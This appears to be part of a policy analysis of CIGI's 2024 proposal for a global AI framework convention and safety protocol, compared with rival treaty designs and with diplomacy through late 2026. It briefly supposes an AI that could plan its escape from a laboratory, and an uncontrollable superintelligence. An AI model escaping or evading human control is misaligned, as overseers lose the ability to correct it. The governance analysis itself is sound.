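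A stand-alone safety treaty would be the obvious alternative if speed mattered most. Villalobos and Maas note that treaties on weapons of mass destruction tend to have more specific and robust enforcement provisions in the main text. They cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept international safeguards. It opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force 20 months later, in March 1970, although states then had to conclude separate agreements on the inspections. CIGI lists non-proliferation among its partial models but does not explain why its safety rules should wait for a framework when the non-proliferation rules did not.

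Governments might also take years to negotiate a stand-alone treaty, and poorer countries would have less reason to accept one that postponed benefit sharing indefinitely. These are reasons to keep the framework convention, but not to finish it before starting work on safety.

### A treaty with firm duties from the start

Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid of a broad, weak treaty and a narrow, strong one. It would set detailed duties where states already agree and leave the rest to protocols. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is a precedent. Its parties accepted detailed rules on transporting waste but left liability to a later protocol. The table compares the main features Villalobos and Maas recommend with CIGI's design.

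| Villalobos and Maas | Cass-Beggs and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Detailed duties in the convention where states agree | Principles in the convention, with specific duties in the safety protocol |
| A list of protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps by set dates | Nine illustrative subjects, with no duty to negotiate and no dates |
| Verification at once, or a basic system that the Conference of the Parties can develop | Inspections and monitoring under the safety protocol, with general review of implementation under the convention |
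| Economic incentives to join and comply | No specific incentives |

CIGI's design does not fully match any of these recommendations. Leaving the protocols to create most institutions would make sense if the safety protocol followed within months. If it took as long as the Kyoto Protocol did to enter into force, states would have a Conference of the Parties and a set of principles but no inspectors for more than a decade.

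The recommended duty to negotiate would be the easiest to add, since a state could accept a timetable without accepting the result, but the duty would help only a little. The committee on organised crime mostly met its deadline because governments wanted the treaties, and a government that opposed an AI protocol could attend every meeting and still refuse to ratify.

Firm duties would achieve more, but there may be less agreement to build on than Villalobos and Maas suggest. They propose prohibiting highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, might be misaligned or would be very easy to misuse. They cite UN resolutions endorsing "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and growing support among governments and experts for prohibiting some types and uses, as evidence of common ground. States that endorse those adjectives can still disagree about which systems to prohibit. Companies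 already sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so negotiators would also need to define long-term planning systems much more narrowly before major AI powers would consider prohibiting them.

Villalobos and Maas suggest making market access depend on meeting international safety standards, or offering some of the benefits of AI only to states that comply with an AI treaty. The non-proliferation regime works similarly, offering help with civilian nuclear technology to states that accept its limits. CIGI already plans protocols on access and benefit sharing, which could provide the reward. But states would join each protocol separately, so a state could take the benefits and decline the safety rules unless negotiators linked the two. If they did, people in a country whose government refused to comply could lose access to useful AI tools.

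### The framework convention on AI that already exists

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law shows what governments have accepted so far. Governments negotiated it in about two years, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin. The Council adopted the text in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Meyer's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024) reports that the Council's 46 members and 11 other states took part in the negotiations, and that ten states and the European Union had signed by December 2024.

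The convention requires its parties to protect democratic processes, privacy and equality from harm by AI, and to provide for transparency and oversight, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *First binding international treaty on use of AI*. They must also promote reliable systems and provide controlled settings for testing them. In a policy brief, GPPi (2026) calls the convention an imperfect but solid foundation, and a rare case of international cooperation producing concrete results on AI.

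Villalobos and Maas consider most of the convention's duties redundant, since states already had similar ones under international law, and find less attention in it to the risks of the most advanced models. They also criticise its exceptions for private companies, national security, defence and work done before a system is deployed. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise concluded in September 2024 that the private sector and important government uses remained relatively underregulated.

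These exceptions cover much of what CIGI's safety protocol would regulate. Private companies develop most of the leading models, and some of the worst dangers involve national security. CIGI's tiers would also have to apply before deployment, because a prohibition is meant to stop a system from being built. The Council of Europe reached agreement in two years partly by leaving these subjects out or letting each party decide how to handle them. Its speed is therefore weak evidence that states could agree as quickly on a licensing system or a joint laboratory.

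Membership is another obstacle to using this convention as the global treaty. States outside the Council can join, but Villalobos and Maas note that those outside the original group need the unanimous consent of the existing parties. Many may not want to accept rules they had little part in writing. Brazil declined to sign the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime until 2022, and India still had not signed when Villalobos and Maas wrote, partly because neither country had helped to negotiate it. CIGI's plan to include all countries from the beginning would avoid that grievance, but it would also bring into the negotiations the disagreements that the Council of Europe left out.

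## How was the proposal received, and what has happened since?

CIGI's proposal seems to have drawn little public response. A brief web search found no government statements, press coverage or articles directly criticising it, though such a search can easily miss things. Some specialists, including Villalobos and Maas, have engaged with it. Scholefield and colleagues cite it in their 2025 review for its tiers, joint laboratory and nine possible protocols, but recommend a different treaty.

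### Why a sympathetic review chose another design

Two of the three reviewers work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to human survival, and all three agree with CIGI that the danger calls for a binding treaty. The treaty they propose would set a compute threshold, and any model above it would have to pass evaluations by AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced AI. The institutes would examine a model's inner workings at intervals during its development. If they judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management.

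One reason for the difference is scope. Scholefield and colleagues left unemployment and global inequality out of their review, and a treaty on safety alone does not need a parent convention that could cover eight other subjects.

The reviewers also wanted something governments could begin using quickly. The European Union already had a compute threshold in law. The British and American institutes had jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and Japan, Singapore, France, Canada and the EU had institutes or similar bodies. CIGI's council, commission and laboratory, by contrast, would have to be new or adapted from bodies with other jobs. But the existing network had a large gap because China had no official institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. The reviewers say their treaty would need both China and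 the United States to be effective.

The sharpest disagreement is over the joint laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues would give no exemption to an international research institute, and they list CIGI's proposal among those they differ from on this point, without explaining why. CIGI's plan could let the laboratory develop a system too risky for any company, whereas theirs would ban that system everywhere. A complete ban avoids the questions of where to put the laboratory and who would control it, but it leaves governments no shared way to pursue the benefits of a system they have forbidden their companies to build.

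If a compute threshold replaces risk tiers, the institutes must still decide which models above the threshold are too dangerous, so the measurement problem remains.

### Would the main powers agree to any treaty?

The objection that rivalry and slow ratification would block a treaty applies to both designs. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick had already raised it three months before CIGI's paper, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that major powers and leading companies have strong incentives to resist global rules, and they expect treaties on many AI issues to be impossible in the short and medium term. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Huw Roberts and his co-authors reached a similar view in a 2024 article in *International Affairs*.

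Klein and Patrick see three advantages in relying on a regime complex instead. Different institutions can work on science, access and military uses at the same time. A few willing countries can go ahead where universal talks would fail. And governments can start with declarations and voluntary norms, some of which may later become law. They acknowledge that, with nobody in charge, there will be gaps and duplication, and that a country that dislikes one forum can turn to another or set up a rival. They see cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers has badly fragmented its rules.

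The two approaches could fit together. Klein and Patrick count the UN climate convention and the Montreal Protocol as parts of the regime complex for climate change, so a framework convention on AI could be one part of a wider patchwork. They would differ with a plan like CIGI's over when states could agree to it, which is a serious disagreement because the case for CIGI's plan rests on urgency.

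Cass-Beggs and colleagues anticipated much of this, conceding that their plan may need more international cooperation than states have ever managed, at a time of polarised politics and geopolitical tension. They argue that the scale of the risks and benefits gives states enormous incentives to cooperate. They cite surveys in which the public was wary of advanced AI and supported efforts to reduce its risks. They also point out that the United States and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration and had shown a common interest in keeping autonomous weapons under human oversight and out of nuclear systems.

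The nuclear example was borne out in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government wanted to hand that decision to AI, so they gave up little by agreeing. A safety protocol would require both to give up or share systems they want.

### What the Initiative did next

CIGI had more than one plan. In September 2024 it published *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, which proposes that private donors, rather than a treaty conference, get an international body started.

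The Global AI Risks Initiative later developed the least finished part of its design, the joint laboratory. In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) compare a shared laboratory with an "AGI Manhattan Project", in which one country would try to build human-level AI by itself. They discuss how to govern the laboratory, prevent leaks of sensitive information and respond if its work produced a global threat. They model it on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens. The comparison helps with accidents and theft but less with loss of control, because a virus can't plan its escape as an AI might.

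The Initiative also took its concerns to the Canadian government. In March 2025, CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They discussed five scenarios for 2030, ranging from a stall in AI progress to an uncontrollable superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at most or all cognitive tasks. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the resulting report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, appeared in 2026.

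Its central recommendation on international control is that governments should prevent anyone in the world from developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence until a legitimate and qualified process finds the global risk tolerable. This is firmer than anything in the 2024 paper, whose tiers would have restricted any kind of system according to its rating. The new recommendation would prohibit these two kinds of system by default and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to lift the prohibition.

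Some of the earlier design remains. Experts would still estimate the risks and benefits of a system, and a political process would decide how much risk to accept. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also expect that preventing an uncontrollable superintelligence would require a binding agreement, "at a minimum, between leading AI powers", and they cite the 2024 paper as an example. But they don't repeat the four tiers, five institutions or nine protocols, and they give much less attention to sharing the benefits of AI between countries.

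The joint laboratory was first proposed to keep dangerous work out of the race between developers. Cass-Beggs and da Mota now also suggest it as a defence against tyranny, in case people do manage to control a superintelligence and a small group seizes it. If rival military powers ran the laboratory together, each could threaten to retaliate against any member that tried to take the system for itself. This arrangement relies much less on trust than a research centre working for all humanity would, and it may be more realistic.

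The workshop discussions suggest how little trust there would be. Some participants described sole Chinese control of a superintelligence as the worst possible outcome. Those who considered sole American control worried that the country in charge might sign an agreement, pretend to destroy its system and carry on in secret. Several people in the closing session favoured international monitoring of AI capabilities, but one predicted that mutual disarmament would not happen.

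Cass-Beggs and da Mota answer the feasibility objection better than the 2024 paper did. They chose their recommendations for effectiveness, without asking whether governments would accept them today, because political limits can shift suddenly, as they did in the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. If the leading powers refuse to cooperate for now, other governments can prepare agreements for them to join later, so the current deadlock is a reason to draft early. This argument assumes that a crisis would leave enough time to sign an agreement, but there is little reason to expect that in their own scenario of a rogue superintelligence.

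The workshop is the closest documented contact between the Initiative's ideas and a government, but it does not amount to Canadian support for a treaty. The report does not necessarily reflect the views of the participants or their organisations. In August 2026 RAS-NSA (2026), a Canadian research network on strategic affairs, published a policy paper that used the exercise to argue for preparing for human-level or superhuman AI within five years. It also reported that more than thirty members of parliament and senators from different parties had called superintelligence a national security priority. Interest in the danger has clearly spread in Ottawa, but it is unknown whether interest in CIGI's convention has also grown.

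### The five next steps and the diplomacy of 2026

Cass-Beggs and colleagues ended their paper with five next steps: refine the convention and protocol with governments and other interested groups, stress-test the proposed measures, encourage existing forums to adopt them, fund more research, and start drafting and adopting agreements.

The Initiative has made the most progress on research. The Ottawa workshop was a partial stress test, since participants considered what governments should do in difficult futures but did not test the licensing system or the council against them. As for refining the text, the 2026 report still cites the original discussion paper on a binding agreement, rather than a model treaty.

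In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members committed to an independent international scientific panel on AI, and there is now also a UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is the closest equivalent to CIGI's proposed scientific commission, but it advises governments, whereas the commission's ratings would determine who could legally build a system.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) makes a proposal similar in form to CIGI's. It recommends a single framework instrument with annexes that governments could negotiate and implement, rather than another declaration of principles. It cites unequal benefits, control over the infrastructure that AI depends on, and incompatible regulations as reasons, but not catastrophic risk. A framework with annexes evidently appeals to people with other priorities,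 as CIGI hoped, but they might not choose to negotiate safety first.

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). This is the closest diplomacy has come to CIGI's fifth step, but a secretary-general can't start treaty negotiations alone, and a framework need not be a treaty.

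Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Alerts and outside testing would be useful parts of a safety protocol, but CIGI's tiers depend on common limits. The United States and China, whose companies such limits would most affect, did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did Google or Meta.

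So far, events fit Klein and Patrick's forecast better than CIGI's hopes. Progress has come through voluntary promises and small groups, while the two governments that matter most have not accepted binding limits on their most advanced systems. But the regime complex has not produced common limits either, so these events do little to vindicate it. Nothing in the public record shows that CIGI's paper influenced the UN process or the Paris Call.

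### A "small" chance within a few years

In June 2024 Cass-Beggs and colleagues wrote that there was a real, "albeit small", possibility that developers would build AI systems posing global-scale risks within the next few years. Cass-Beggs has since sounded more urgent. According to an undated Meetup notice for one of his talks, most informed estimates put autonomous systems that could threaten human extinction 2 to 10 years away. In the 2026 report, Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that human-level AI and superintelligence, with the global risks they bring, could be as little as one to two years away. They add that even a five percent chance of either within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plan.

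Some forecasters now think the chance is far higher. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its authors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. These forecasts are about ability, and a very capable system might turn out to be safe. But the 2024 paper's estimate was also about when dangerous systems might exist, not when they would cause a disaster. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right, the paper underestimated the chance when it called it "small".

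Shorter timelines strengthen the argument for acting early, but they also make a treaty harder to justify because it could take years to bind anyone. Even if governments met Guterres's deadline and adopted a framework convention in November 2027, its first protocol would not bind any members until December 2030, assuming it came into force as quickly as the one on human trafficking, the fastest of the earlier cases.
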